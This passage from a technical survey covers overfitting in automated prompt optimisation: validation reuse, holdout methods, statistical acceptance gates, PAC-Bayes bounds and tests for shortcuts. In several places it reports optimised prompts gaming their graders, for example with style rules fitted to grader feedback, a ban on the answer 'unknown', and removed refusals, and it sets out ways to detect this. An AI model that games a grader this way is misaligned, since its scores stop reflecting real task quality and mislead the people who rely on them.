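Drawing a new validation set each round stops one lucky score from influencing all later comparisons, but it requires many more labelled examples. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting, with three runs, and it did not raise the final gain.

Keeping the search as it is and measuring the result once on examples it never used takes less computation. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final prompts on 64 such examples. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number used to score candidates with a 16-example validation set. The reported gain was no longer exaggerated on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, which would take several hundred examples.

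*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a team that skipped this step while optimising prompts for a model that checks AI-written clinical notes. New prompts gained five to seven points on the 20 consultations used to accept them, but the gains did not appear on 47 held-out consultations. By then the team had already released one of the prompts, which raised false alarms in 21.9% of cases on new data. In a later search, the team released a prompt only if it beat the old one on the held-out consultations, and none did. This safeguard works only once, because if the team keeps searching until a prompt passes, the held-out consultations become another validation set.

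### The reusable holdout

Some statistical methods allow repeated use of the same held-out examples by limiting how much information about them the search receives. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes one called Thresholdout. It compares each candidate's average scores on the training and holdout sets. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

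The method suits large datasets better than the few dozen examples common in prompt optimisation. Its guarantee depends on the quantity

2B / (noise × n)

where B is the budget and n the size of the holdout set. This quantity limits how much the answers can depend on any single example, and smaller values give stronger protection. With 50 examples and a budget of five, keeping it at 1 requires noise of 0.2, or typically 20 points. Noise of that size would hide most real improvements. With 5,000 examples, the same protection would need noise of only 0.2 points.

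Another limit of the reusable holdout, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), is that the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of its size.

### Choosing the prompt that wins most resamples

Another remedy favours prompts whose lead doesn't depend on a few particular examples. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, combine this idea with changes to how candidates arise. Their method has three phases:

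1. A language model sorts all of the training errors into three to seven patterns. In the setting they use for comparison, GEPA looks at only three errors at a time.
2. Four separate requests ask for prompts that fix the patterns, shorten the text, soften rules that apply too often, or add facts about the subject. The system then combines and refines the best results, keeping at most ten candidates.
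3. The system draws 20 resamples from the 30 validation examples. Each resample has 30 entries, but some examples appear several times and others not at all. The prompt that wins the most resamples becomes the final choice, with ties going to the shorter prompt.

Starting from deliberately weak prompts, ESPO averaged 74.67% on the test sets of seven benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GEPA averaged 70.91%. ESPO's prompts were 47% shorter. With better starting prompts, ESPO led by 4.8 points.

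The benefit of resampling is less clear. On a task of classifying tweets, adding resampling to GEPA raised accuracy by 3.6 points, while adding only the four kinds of request lowered it by 1.2. Liu and colleagues conclude that more varied candidates do harm without more reliable selection. But averaged over all seven benchmarks, the four kinds of request alone raised accuracy by 1.5 points, and resampling alone by 1.6. In another comparison on the tweets, the full method scored 73.8% with one resample and 74.8% with twenty, a difference of five of the 500 test tweets, which is well within sampling error. A nearly identical setup without resampling scored 70.6% elsewhere in the paper, so results seem to vary by about 3 points between runs.

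There is also reason to expect a modest effect, because all the resamples come from the same 30 examples. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong choice falls rapidly with the number of resamples if the truly best prompt wins more than half of them. But if the 30 examples happen to favour a worse prompt, most of the resamples will too, and drawing more will make the wrong choice more stable. Resampling can show that a lead depends on one or two examples, but it is no substitute for testing on new ones.

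Resampling at least takes little extra computation. Liu and colleagues list scoring every candidate on every resample as a drawback, but their target model runs at a setting meant to give the same answer every time. The system could therefore score each candidate once on the 30 examples and calculate its score on each resample from those results.

### Requiring a minimum gain

An optimiser can also reject small improvements. *HERO* (2026), a method for prompts that generate programs, compares four candidates with the current prompt on 50 examples and spends further evaluations on the promising ones. It accepts the best candidate only if the estimated improvement exceeds 1 point. This threshold rules out trivial changes but gives little protection against luck, because the standard error on 50 examples is at least 2 points under HERO's own assumptions.

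Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE: A Statistical Acceptance Gate for Self-Evolving Agents*, replace SkillOpt's rule of accepting any improvement with a stricter one that takes noise into account. (Their SAGE is unrelated to the system of Zhu and colleagues.) The new rule counts only the validation examples that an edit fixes or breaks. If a fix and a break count equally, the test calculates the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each of these examples, would give at least as many heads as there were fixes. With five fixes and three breaks, that probability is 36%, so the edit fails. With eight fixes and no breaks, it is 0.4%, so the edit passes. The rule can also give breaks more weight, and it caps the share of solved examples that an edit may break.

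Across four models and five benchmarks, this rule gave a higher final score than SkillOpt's own rule in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. The scores have no error margins. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test controls the error of a single comparison but not of a whole search that keeps reusing the same validation set.

Hu and Tang found no such benefit. In their study, a test that weighs fixes and breaks equally gave 7.4 and 12.3 points less real improvement on TREC than accepting any gain. Choosing a candidate on half the validation set and confirming it on the other half did not help either. With 16 examples, a candidate that breaks nothing must fix five to pass at the usual 5% level, so a strict test will reject many good rewrites. Reusing the validation set may also create its own threshold, because once a lucky prompt is accepted, its inflated score is hard for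 even a better candidate to beat.

The two studies differ in their models, tasks and starting texts, and Wang and colleagues tuned their rule on held-out data. A strict test seems most useful when edits often break examples that the prompt already solves. Under SkillOpt's rule, accepted edits broke more than a quarter of the solved examples on two of the five benchmarks, and those two gained the most from the stricter rule. When a search starts from a poor one-line prompt, there are fewer solved examples to break, and rejecting a good first rewrite does more harm.

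### Exploring more and validating less

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, seem to recommend less validation. Their method first builds a pool of 100 prompts without using the validation set. A model revises a prompt after seeing the answers that prompt produced for three training examples, including at least one wrong answer. The revision joins the pool if it scores higher than the original on the same three examples, and it can then be revised in turn. The method then scores only 20 of the prompts on the full validation set and returns the best.

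They tested two ways of choosing the 20. One picks them at random, apart from always including the starting prompt. The other uses a small neural network to predict scores from the wording, and also favours prompts unlike those already validated. The table gives average test scores over five benchmarks:

| Method | Full validations | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | none | 19.4% | 41.4% |
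| GEPA | 30 | 21.3% | 43.0% |
| 20 chosen at random | 20 | 22.0% | 45.2% |
| 20 chosen by prediction | 20 | 22.8% | 45.7% |

The predictor beat random choice in five of the ten combinations of model and benchmark and lost in the other five. The advantage over GEPA therefore probably comes more from the pool than from how the predictor chooses within it. Zhou and Cheng built one pool for each combination, so a different pool might change the individual results. They also did not match the total compute used by the two methods.

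Their advice is compatible with using more validation examples, because they reduce only the number of candidates. They still scored each of the 20 prompts on 300 validation examples, or 122 on one benchmark. Scoring 20 prompts on 300 examples takes 6,000 evaluations, the same as scoring all 100 prompts on 60 examples. With a σ of 0.240, the formula gives a false gain of 3.4 points for the first plan and 9.4 for the second. However, the best prompt may be among the 80 that the first plan never validates. That may partly explain why choosing among more candidates helped in the experiments of Melcer and colleagues.

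The quick screening on three examples cannot replace full validation, because the optimiser model has just seen those examples and their errors. A narrow rule written for one of them can easily pass. In the shop example, the sentence about the smoking heater would enter the pool as soon as message 3 appeared in a group.

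## How far a written prompt can overfit

One added sentence corrects the target model's error on the smoking heater, but correcting a thousand unrelated errors this way would take about a thousand sentences. A short instruction has no room for them, so if it leads the model to answer nearly all of a thousand examples correctly, it must rely on some regularity in the examples. Learning theory turns this intuition into an upper limit on the generalisation gap, which depends on how much information the prompt contains and how many examples the search used.

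### How much a prompt can store

A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives P(p), the probability of the whole prompt p. The prompt's *surprisal* is ln(1/P(p)), measured in nats. A token with a probability of 1 in 20 has a surprisal of ln 20, or about 3 nats, so a prompt of twenty such tokens has a surprisal of about 60 nats. Names and figures usually have a higher surprisal per token than stock phrases.

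Every prompt of 60 nats or less has a probability of at least e⁻⁶⁰. The probabilities of all prompts add up to at most 1, so there can be no more than e⁶⁰ such prompts. If the target model always answers the same input in the same way, each prompt produces one set of answers. A thousand yes/no questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about e⁶⁹³, possible sets of answers, so prompts of up to 60 nats can produce only a tiny fraction of them. If someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin, almost certainly no prompt of up to 60 nats would match them all.

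Fifty questions have only 2⁵⁰ possible sets of answers, or about e³⁵. There are about e⁶⁰ possible 60-nat prompts, so each set of answers could have its own prompt, and counting no longer rules out memorisation. The number of possible prompts equals the number of answer sets at about 87 questions.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that a short prompt can, in principle, overfit severely. They construct a model in which each prompt picks out one particular sample of examples. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, their theorem implies that a 20-token prompt can make this model answer 50 examples correctly and at least 90% of all other inputs incorrectly. Nobody would build such a model for practical use. An ordinary language model follows the meaning of a prompt, and few short English texts would lead it to give 50 arbitrary answers.

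### The bound

Suppose someone fixes the probabilities P(p) before seeing the data, and the n training examples are independent draws from one source. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt p satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(p)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ]

Here the true error is the expected loss L_D(p), and δ is the accepted risk that the statement fails. The square root is the allowance for overfitting. It comes from a short argument:

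1. For one prompt chosen in advance, the chance that its training error is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality.
2. A search can choose among many prompts, so each prompt gets a share of the accepted risk, equal to δ × P(p). Probable prompts get larger shares.
3. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × P(p) and solving for ε gives the square root.
4. The shares add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, no prompt exceeds its allowance, including the one that the search happens to pick.

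The result is a simple member of a family called PAC-Bayes bounds, which compare what a learner chose with a *prior*, a set of probabilities fixed in advance. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, and the allowances are:

| Cost of the prompt | 50 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 nats | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 600 nats | 2.46 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

A 60-nat prompt that makes no mistakes on 1,000 examples has a true error of at most 18%. With only 50 examples, the bound rises to 79%, which gives no assurance on a yes/no task. A bound above 100% is uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 100%. A prompt with ten times as many nats needs about ten times as many examples for the same guarantee.

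SkillOpt's finished skill files contain between 300 and 2,000 tokens. At 3 nats per token, limiting the allowance for overfitting to 10 points would take about 45,000 examples for the shortest file and 300,000 for the longest. Optimisers typically use a few dozen to a few hundred. The files may not overfit, but their training scores can't rule it out.

A separate validation set avoids most of this penalty. If twenty prompts are finished before any of them is scored on the validation set, each can have a prior probability of 1/20, however long it is. The penalty for choosing one is then ln 20, or about 3 nats, and with 300 validation examples the allowance is 0.10. GEPA's validation set does not meet this condition, because its scores influence which prompts the optimiser model revises.

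The formula does not depend on the target model's size, provided its weights were fixed before anyone drew the examples. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use the same reasoning for models that classify other models' outputs as safe or unsafe. They adjust the weights of an existing safety model and count the bits needed to record the adjustment. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest adjustment takes 80 bits, or about 55 nats, roughly as much as a one-sentence prompt. Across five models and four benchmarks, the tightness of the bounds depended more on the adjustment's complexity than on the model's size.

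### Prompts for image classifiers

In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) calculated such bounds for prompts given to CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. A CLIP classifier has one short text for each class and assigns an image to the class whose text matches it best. The team built these texts one token at a time, at each step trying every token in CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 and keeping the one that gave the highest training accuracy. They compared this search to an overeager engineer trying every possible word.

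They then calculated two bounds. One treats all tokens as equally likely, so it depends only on the length of the prompts. The other uses the language model LLaMA-7B as the prior. The table gives results for CLIP's larger version, with δ = 0.01. The ImageNet prompts were handwritten, and the search produced the others.

| Image collection | Training error | Test error | Bound from length | Bound with LLaMA |
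|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome | 7.0% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

On ImageNet, the bound with LLaMA is only 6 points above the test error. Earlier neural network bounds whose priors were not tuned to the data were above 90% on the same dataset.

For the searched prompts, the bound from length is safer to quote. The CIFAR-10 figures imply that the prompts had about 100 tokens in total, which would take about 1,080 nats to encode if all tokens were equally likely, but only about 140 with LLaMA. The LLaMA figure works out to 1.4 nats per token, which is surprisingly low for text chosen for its classification accuracy. In a related search limited to English words, the selected prompts contained "froggery" and "horsemonger", yet their test error was only 3.3%.

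Akinwande and colleagues also replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones. Neural networks trained in the usual way can memorise random labels, but with prompts, training and test accuracy fell together. The counting argument predicts this when there are far more examples than a short prompt can store.

The prompts overfit when there was little data. With 20 CIFAR-10 images per class, or 200 in all, the search reached a training error of 2.0% and a test error of 13.8%, with a generalisation bound of 63.4%. A method with a worse bound can still generalise better. A conventional classifier trained on CLIP's numerical description of the same images had a test error of 3.8%, but its bound was 259%, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%.

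The bounds also assume that CLIP was not pretrained on the training images. The team could not check this because CLIP's pretraining data is not public. The same problem arises when a language model has been trained on a benchmark's questions and answers.

### Bounds with a few hundred examples

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to get informative bounds from the amounts of data that prompt optimisers usually have. They gave the prior some context. A text is unlikely to begin with a question about hate speech, but such a question is much more likely after a sentence announcing a prompt for detecting hate speech. Adding a sentence like this reduced the negative log-probability of "Does this input contain hate speech?" from 39.6 to 26.9 nats.

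The task was to label online comments as hate speech or not, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the target model and 150 to 300 examples. ProTeGi, the textual-gradient method, ran for 200 steps. Most runs searched for the prompt with the lowest bound, which accounts for both training error and cost, while one comparison run searched only for accuracy. Because ProTeGi tests promising prompts on more examples, the bounds in the table are recalculated as if every prompt had been tested on 160.

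| Optimised prompt | Context for the prior | Cost in nats | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-word definition of hate speech (accuracy only) | Task sentence | 83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95% |
| "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" | None | 44.5 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 73% |
| "Is this hate speech?" | Task sentence | 17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 47% |
| "Does this statement contain hate speech? (Yes/No)" | Optimised text | 28.9 | 13.3% | 10.4% | 59% |

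The search that optimised only for accuracy found the longest prompt, which had the lowest training error but a test error more than 5 points higher. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" did better on the test set than on the training examples. But the margins of uncertainty for the test errors overlap, so the results only suggest that shorter prompts generalise better.

The best bound, 47%, is barely better than tossing a coin, and Madras and colleagues accept that it may be too high to be useful. It is also hard to reproduce, because the formula they print for the experiment gives about 61% for the same prompt. However, the simpler bound given earlier in this section is 38% at the same 90% confidence, if all prompts were evaluated on the same 160 examples. So their main point still holds that, with a good prior, a few hundred examples can give a very short prompt a non-trivial guarantee.

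The optimised context in the last row should be treated with more caution. The team chose it to maximise the probability of four prompts from an earlier run. If that run used the same examples, the prior was not fixed before seeing the data, and the bound does not strictly hold. Their theorem avoids this problem by reserving some examples for choosing the prior and counting only the rest in n.

### Gaps measured in practice

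The bounds limit how much a search could overfit in the worst case. The drop from validation to test score shows how much performance optimised prompts lose in practice, although the validation score is also inflated by luck, because the search selects prompts that happen to score well on the validation set.

*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared optimised instructions with optimised worked examples, which are solved problems placed in the prompt for the model to imitate. The worked examples were the target model's own correct answers on the validation set. One method scored up to 32 combinations of three examples on that set and kept the best. The instructions came from optimisers such as APE, ProTeGi and OPRO, which had the same limit of 32 prompts. The target models included PaLM 2 and early versions of Gemini.

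In every combination of model and task collection compared, optimised worked examples had a smaller gap between validation and test accuracy than optimised instructions. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions with small validation sets, the instructions improved validation accuracy at least as much as the worked examples did, but the improvement did not carry over to the test set. With PaLM 2 on a group of difficult reasoning tasks, an unoptimised instruction with the best worked examples scored 72.9% on the test set, compared with 68.1% for the best optimised instruction alone. Combining optimised instructions with optimised examples gave 77.3%.

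Some of the optimised instructions contained worked examples too, because the optimiser model had copied a target model's mistake into the text, sometimes word for word. In a prompt about the order of adjectives, these copied passages alone gave 80.5% accuracy, the rest of the prompt gave 71.0%, and the full prompt gave 84.5%. Text copied from particular examples can therefore help on others, even though it looks like memorisation.

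Agrawal and colleagues repeated the comparison of gaps with GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3 8B on six benchmarks and got a different result. GEPA's instructions had a smaller gap than the prompts from MIPROv2, an optimiser that tunes instructions and worked examples together. They interpret this as evidence that instructions written after reflecting on errors now generalise well, and suggest that newer models are better at following instructions and at reflecting on their own outputs.

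The ranking of the two optimisers is more informative than the size of their gaps, because even a prompt that had not overfitted could show a gap on some benchmarks, where the validation and test sets differ systematically. IFBench measures how well models follow instructions, and its test set contains 58 types of requirement that do not appear in its validation set. For AIME, the mathematics competition, the validation problems come from 2022 to 2024 and the test problems from 2025. Reflection also did not always produce instructions that worked on the test set. With Qwen3 8B, a version of GEPA that also merges prompts reduced the IFBench test score from 36.9% to 28.2%.

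Later measurements of the gap between validation and test gains vary a lot between benchmarks. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, optimised prompts for MMLU gained 2.9 points in validation and 2.6 on the test set, while those for the other benchmarks gained 15.0 and 8.9. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, varied the examples given to the optimiser model. Showing it only failures gave the largest average test gain, 8.0 points, and tied with showing a mix of successes and failures for the best ranking on small gaps, although failures alone might be expected to produce narrow repairs and large gaps. Zhou and Cheng warn that the gap describes the results but does not directly measure overfitting.

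The same caution applies to a result in *MAGE* (2026). After GEPA used 30 training examples, its prompts scored 34.0% on the test set, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt. *MAGE* attributes this to severe overfitting. With 50 test questions, a fall of 28 points is much too large for sampling error, but an instruction that broke the answer format could also have caused it. A high training score alongside the low test score would point to overfitting.

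### A memorised answer key that did not help

GEPA's standard request encourages the optimiser model to copy facts from the examples. The request is for "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task", on the grounds that the target model may not have access to it later. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such facts inflate the score. They optimised the two prompts of an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. A wrong answer scored zero, and the score for a correct one depended on the quality of its citations.

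The experiment used 24 training questions, 24 validation questions and 500 test questions, with no topic in more than one set. GEPA raised the validation score from 0.672 to 0.874, but the test score only from 0.702 to 0.781. Nearly half of the winning prompts' text was answers to training questions, so memorisation seemed the obvious explanation for the difference.

To check this, the team ran the original and optimised prompts on the 24 training questions and on 96 new questions about the same topics. The memorised answers earned no extra reward, even on the questions they came from, possibly because the agent could already look them up in its documents. Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference between the validation and test gains to selection on a small sample with a noisy grader.

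The optimised prompts were about 2,500 words longer than the originals. At 3 nats per word, the added text would amount to about 7,600 nats, and with 24 examples the bound on overfitting would exceed 12, which is too loose to be informative. Yet the gain on new topics was real, and two further runs of the search also produced significant gains. The prompts had ample room to overfit, and stored answers took up much of it, but this did not account for their inflated score. The 100-step experiment by Melcer and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since repeated passes through 30 examples did not lead to memorisation.

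### Shortcuts within the bound

A bound on the generalisation gap offers no protection against a shortcut that holds throughout the source. In the shop example, the order-number rule is shorter than the intended rule, so it will probably cost less. Suppose the shortcut costs 45 nats and the intended rule 80, and both are scored on 1,000 messages from the shop's two forms, with training errors of 2% and 5%. With δ = 0.05, the bounds are

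shortcut: 0.02 + √(48/2000) ≈ 0.17

intended rule: 0.05 + √(83/2000) ≈ 0.25

A search for the lowest bound would choose the shortcut. Both bounds apply only to messages from the forms, so the shortcut's 50% error on chat messages does not contradict its bound of 17%.

If the context for the prior included the shop's definition of urgency, the intended rule would have a smaller allowance, which could reverse the ranking when there are few messages. With enough messages, both allowances would be negligible and the shortcut would rank higher again.

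*TextReg* calls it "prompt distributional overfitting" when optimisation lowers the training loss but widens the gap between training data and a different target distribution. The bound does not cover flaws in the grader either, because its "true error" is the error the grader would record on new inputs. A prompt that exploits the grader, or gains accuracy by banning the answer "unknown", can satisfy the bound as easily as a sound one.

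Lamb and colleagues therefore require a new calculation whenever a change in the monitored model or its inputs alters the distribution. The shop would have to label a sample of chat messages, which would also reveal the shortcut's 50% error directly.

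## Testing whether an optimised prompt relies on a shortcut

The shop can test the order-number prompt before its chat window opens, using messages that it already has or can write in an afternoon. Each kind of check exposes some failures and misses others:

| Check | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched test set | Selection luck, narrow rules, memorised answers | Shortcuts that also hold in the test set |
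| Paired comparison with the starting prompt | Gains within the noise, damage to examples that used to work | Shortcuts that also hold in the test set |
| Reversed cue | Reliance on a suspected cue | Cues that nobody suspected |
| Results for each answer | Bans on rare answers | Shortcuts that work equally well for every answer |
| Removal of one instruction | Instructions with no effect, patches for one example | Instructions that the prompt repeats elsewhere |
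| Second data source | Regularities peculiar to the first source | Regularities that both sources share |

### Untouched examples and the starting prompt

A test set is useful only if the optimiser has never seen it. In a diagnostic experiment reported in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, an optimiser raised accuracy on 64 questions about hearsay evidence from 68.8% to 73.4%. When it also received those 64 questions as feedback, accuracy rose to 95.3%.

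An evaluation should run the starting prompt and the new prompt on the same test examples and count how many the new prompt fixes and how many it breaks. In another hearsay run in the same paper, validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%, but on 49 test questions the new prompt fixed seven and broke six. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a result at least that good would occur half the time. On an instruction-following task, a new prompt fixed twelve of 42 examples and broke two, and a result at least that good would occur by chance only 0.6% of the time. A few outcomes can change even when the prompt stays the same, as one did when an unchanged prompt was rerun on those 42 examples.

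Both prompts should also run at about the same time. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, ran one prompt on a set of science questions and got scores of 0.87 and 0.89. Two days later, the same prompt scored 0.65, which they attribute to a change on the provider's side. They also found that a commercial gateway sent some requests to a different model during outages, so they now check the model name returned with every answer.

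It is easy to release an optimised prompt that performs worse than the starting prompt if the two are not compared. On a financial analysis task with Qwen3.8-flash, the starting prompt scored about 0.67. A search that began by applying a fixed set of rules to this prompt ended at about 0.57 in three runs and between 0.13 and 0.14 in three others.

The order-number shortcut passes both checks. If the bare request gets 80% of the form messages right and the shortcut gets 98% right, and their errors are unrelated, then on 200 test messages the shortcut will correct about 39 of the bare request's errors and introduce about three new ones.

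### Pairs that differ only in the order number

To separate the order number from urgency, the shop can write each message in two versions:

| With an order number | Without an order number | Correct label for both |
|---|---|---|
| The heater from order 40752 is smoking. What should I do? | The heater from my order is smoking. What should I do? | urgent |
| Someone is in my account and buying things with my card. My last order was 41007. | Someone is in my account and buying things with my card. My last order was in May. | urgent |
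| Do you sell gift cards? I liked what I got in order 40766. | Do you sell gift cards? I liked what I got in my last order. | not urgent |
| Order 41022 arrived, lovely wrapping, thank you. | My order arrived, lovely wrapping, thank you. | not urgent |

Suppose the shop writes 100 such pairs, half of them urgent, and the target model applies each prompt consistently. With the accuracies assumed earlier, the four prompts would give these results:

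| Prompt | Pairs in which the label changes | Pairs with both labels right |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 0 | 95 |
| Lucky winner among twenty rewordings | 0 | 80 |
| Bare request with the heater patch | 0 | 80 |
| Order-number shortcut | 100 | 0 |

The shortcut gets exactly one message right in each pair. The lucky winner and the patched prompt don't use the order number, so this test shows only their ordinary errors.

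Real results will be less clear, because a model may change its answer after any edit. The shop can measure how often this happens by replacing one order number with another in a control set. If 2 in 100 labels change in the control set and 15 in 100 change in the pairs, the presence of an order number probably affects the label.

Both columns of results are needed. Every message in the example pairs mentions an order, so a rule that labels any message mentioning an order as urgent would give both messages in a pair the same label, but that label would be wrong for every non-urgent pair.

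The test can also keep the cue and change the correct answer. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) did this with earlier language models. A model that makes "cabbages" more likely near "vegetarians" can correctly complete a sentence about an imagined world of vegetarians. The experimenters therefore kept the imagined context but made the next sentence about the real world. Most models changed their preferences only slightly. GPT-3 changed them substantially, but only on the larger, synthetic set of sentences. For the shop, a similar test would pair "The heater from order 40752 is smoking" with "The heater from order 40752 is lovely".

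### Results for each answer

Accuracy needs to be measured separately for each type of answer, because an average can hide a collapse on a rare one. In the earlier example of 100 logic questions, banning the answer "unknown" raised overall accuracy. Accuracy rose from 56% to 73% on the 90 questions with a definite answer, but fell from 80% to zero on the ten whose correct answer was "unknown". Refusals also need a separate count, since a search that rewards only correct answers can remove them.

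Rare answers also need more test data than a random sample provides. If 5% of the shop's messages are urgent, a sample of 500 contains about 25 urgent ones. If a prompt catches 80% of those, the estimate of its catch rate has a margin of error of about 16 points. With 200 urgent messages the margin would be under 6 points, but a random sample would need about 4,000 messages to include that many. It would take less work to collect urgent messages separately and weight the results by how common each label is.

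This check would not expose the order-number shortcut on the forms, where it can be right 98% of the time for both labels.

### Removing one instruction at a time

When the gain is real, removing parts of the prompt can show which text produced it. Melcer and colleagues used this method on the prompt that discouraged "unknown".

Yang and Li tested a prompt that GEPA had written for financial analysis with GPT-6. The full prompt raised the score from 0.704 to 0.844. When they removed a block of style rules that GEPA had worked out from the grader's feedback, such as two permitted templates for the summary, the score fell to 0.809. They therefore attribute 0.035 of the gain to gaming the grader and the remaining 0.105 to better instructions.

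The split is uncertain, partly because their standard test set had only 20 examples. They also report a score of 0.891 for GEPA's prompt, and if this was the same text, rerunning it changed the score by more than removing the style rules did. The remaining 10.5 points could come partly from other shortcuts, because the experiment removed only one suspicious block. If the people who read the summaries want those templates, the style rules are part of the task.

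Removing an instruction is most informative when the shop repeats the test on different kinds of data. Replacing the order-number rule with the bare request lowers accuracy on the form messages from 98% to 80%, which shows that the rule produces the gain. The same change raises accuracy on chat messages from 50% to 80%. If an instruction helps on one set and does this much harm on another, although the task is the same, it is probably a shortcut.

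An instruction can matter even if removing it changes nothing, because another sentence may repeat it. Running each section of the prompt alone, as Melcer and colleagues also did, helps to detect such instructions, but it would miss those that work only in combination.

### How many examples a test needs

A paired comparison of two prompts on n examples has a 95% interval of about

± 1.96 × σ / √n

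where σ is the standard deviation of the score difference across examples. If answers are simply right or wrong, and the prompts' results differ on 9% of the examples, σ is about 0.3. If the results differ on a quarter of them, as in the hearsay run with seven fixes and six breaks, it is about 0.5.

| Test examples | Interval with σ = 0.3 | Interval with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points | ±13.9 points |
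| 100 | ±5.9 points | ±9.8 points |
| 500 | ±2.6 points | ±4.4 points |
| 3,500 | ±1.0 point | ±1.7 points |

A test with 100 examples therefore can't confirm a gain of 3 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of size d, the test needs about (2.8 × σ / d)² examples. With σ at 0.3, that is about 280 examples for a gain of 5 points and 780 for a gain of 3.

Running both prompts on the same examples makes the test more precise. If two prompts are each 80% accurate and answer separate sets of 100 examples, the interval for the difference in accuracy is about ±11 percentage points.

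Reversed-cue tests can be smaller, because a prompt that relies fully on the cue fails on nearly every pair. If no label changes in 30 randomly chosen pairs, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of changes is below about 10%. With 100 pairs, the limit is about 3%.

### A second data source

Reversed pairs only test a cue that someone already suspects. Messages from a second source can expose a shortcut that nobody has thought of, as long as they arise in a different way. Messages from another shop that uses the same two forms would probably have the same pattern.

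The starting prompt should run on both sources, because the new one may simply be harder. Greater difficulty alone would lower both prompts' accuracy, but the order-number prompt goes from leading the bare request to trailing it by 30 points on chat messages. A sample of 50 labelled chat messages is enough to detect a gap that large, since the interval is about ±18 points.

A reversal like this shows that the gain does not carry over, but identifying the instruction responsible requires removal tests or reversed pairs.

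### Comparing an optimiser with a plainer search

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) examines whether complicated optimisers owe their gains to their special features. The comparison method, Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search (DCPS), is a simple generate-and-select search like APE. It generates each prompt from a few randomly chosen solved examples and keeps the prompt that scores highest on a fixed validation subset. It doesn't analyse mistakes, rewrite earlier prompts or train the model that writes the prompts.

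The table gives test scores with GPT-4.1-mini as both the target model and the prompt writer:

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GEPA | DCPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several paragraphs) | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
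| PUPA (hiding private details) | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

DCPS used an average of 1,761 model runs per benchmark and cost $7.70, while GEPA used 3,936 and cost $11.34. With Qwen3-8B, DCPS averaged 62.1 and GEPA averaged 62.5. GEPA again led on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, and it also led on AIME by 4 points.

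The tie with GPT-4.1-mini depends on Chen's decision to extend the HoVer search from 620 runs to 7,068 after DCPS scored only 45.7. With the first result, DCPS's average would have been 59.6. The comparison also reports only one seed (a random starting point for the search), which is too little to establish a tie or to rank the methods on any one benchmark.

In a second comparison, Chen switched off the training in StablePrompt, an optimiser that trains its prompt-writing model by reinforcement learning. Over three seeds, accuracy on a group of text classification tasks was 77.1% without training and 76.7% with it. The untrained version cost about a third as much. But training improved results by 1.8 points on MMLU and 2.3 points on a set of text-generation tasks.

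These experiments test where a gain comes from. If DCPS matches GEPA on a task, GEPA's analysis of mistakes was probably not necessary for the gain, but both optimisers may have found the same shortcut. For example, if DCPS showed the shop's labelled messages to a language model, the model could write the order-number rule, and the rule would score well on a validation set from the same forms. Similarly, GEPA's lead on HotpotQA could come from better reasoning instructions or from a regularity that is easier to spot in the mistakes.

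DCPS can also select a prompt that scored well on validation by chance. When Chen gave it three times as many runs on LiveBench-Math, validation accuracy rose but test accuracy fell.

### Reading the prompt

Reading the prompt is the easiest check, and it can suggest which shortcuts to test for with other checks. The shop's staff would spot the order-number rule at once, and many of the grader exploits that GEPA found were written in plain English in its prompts.

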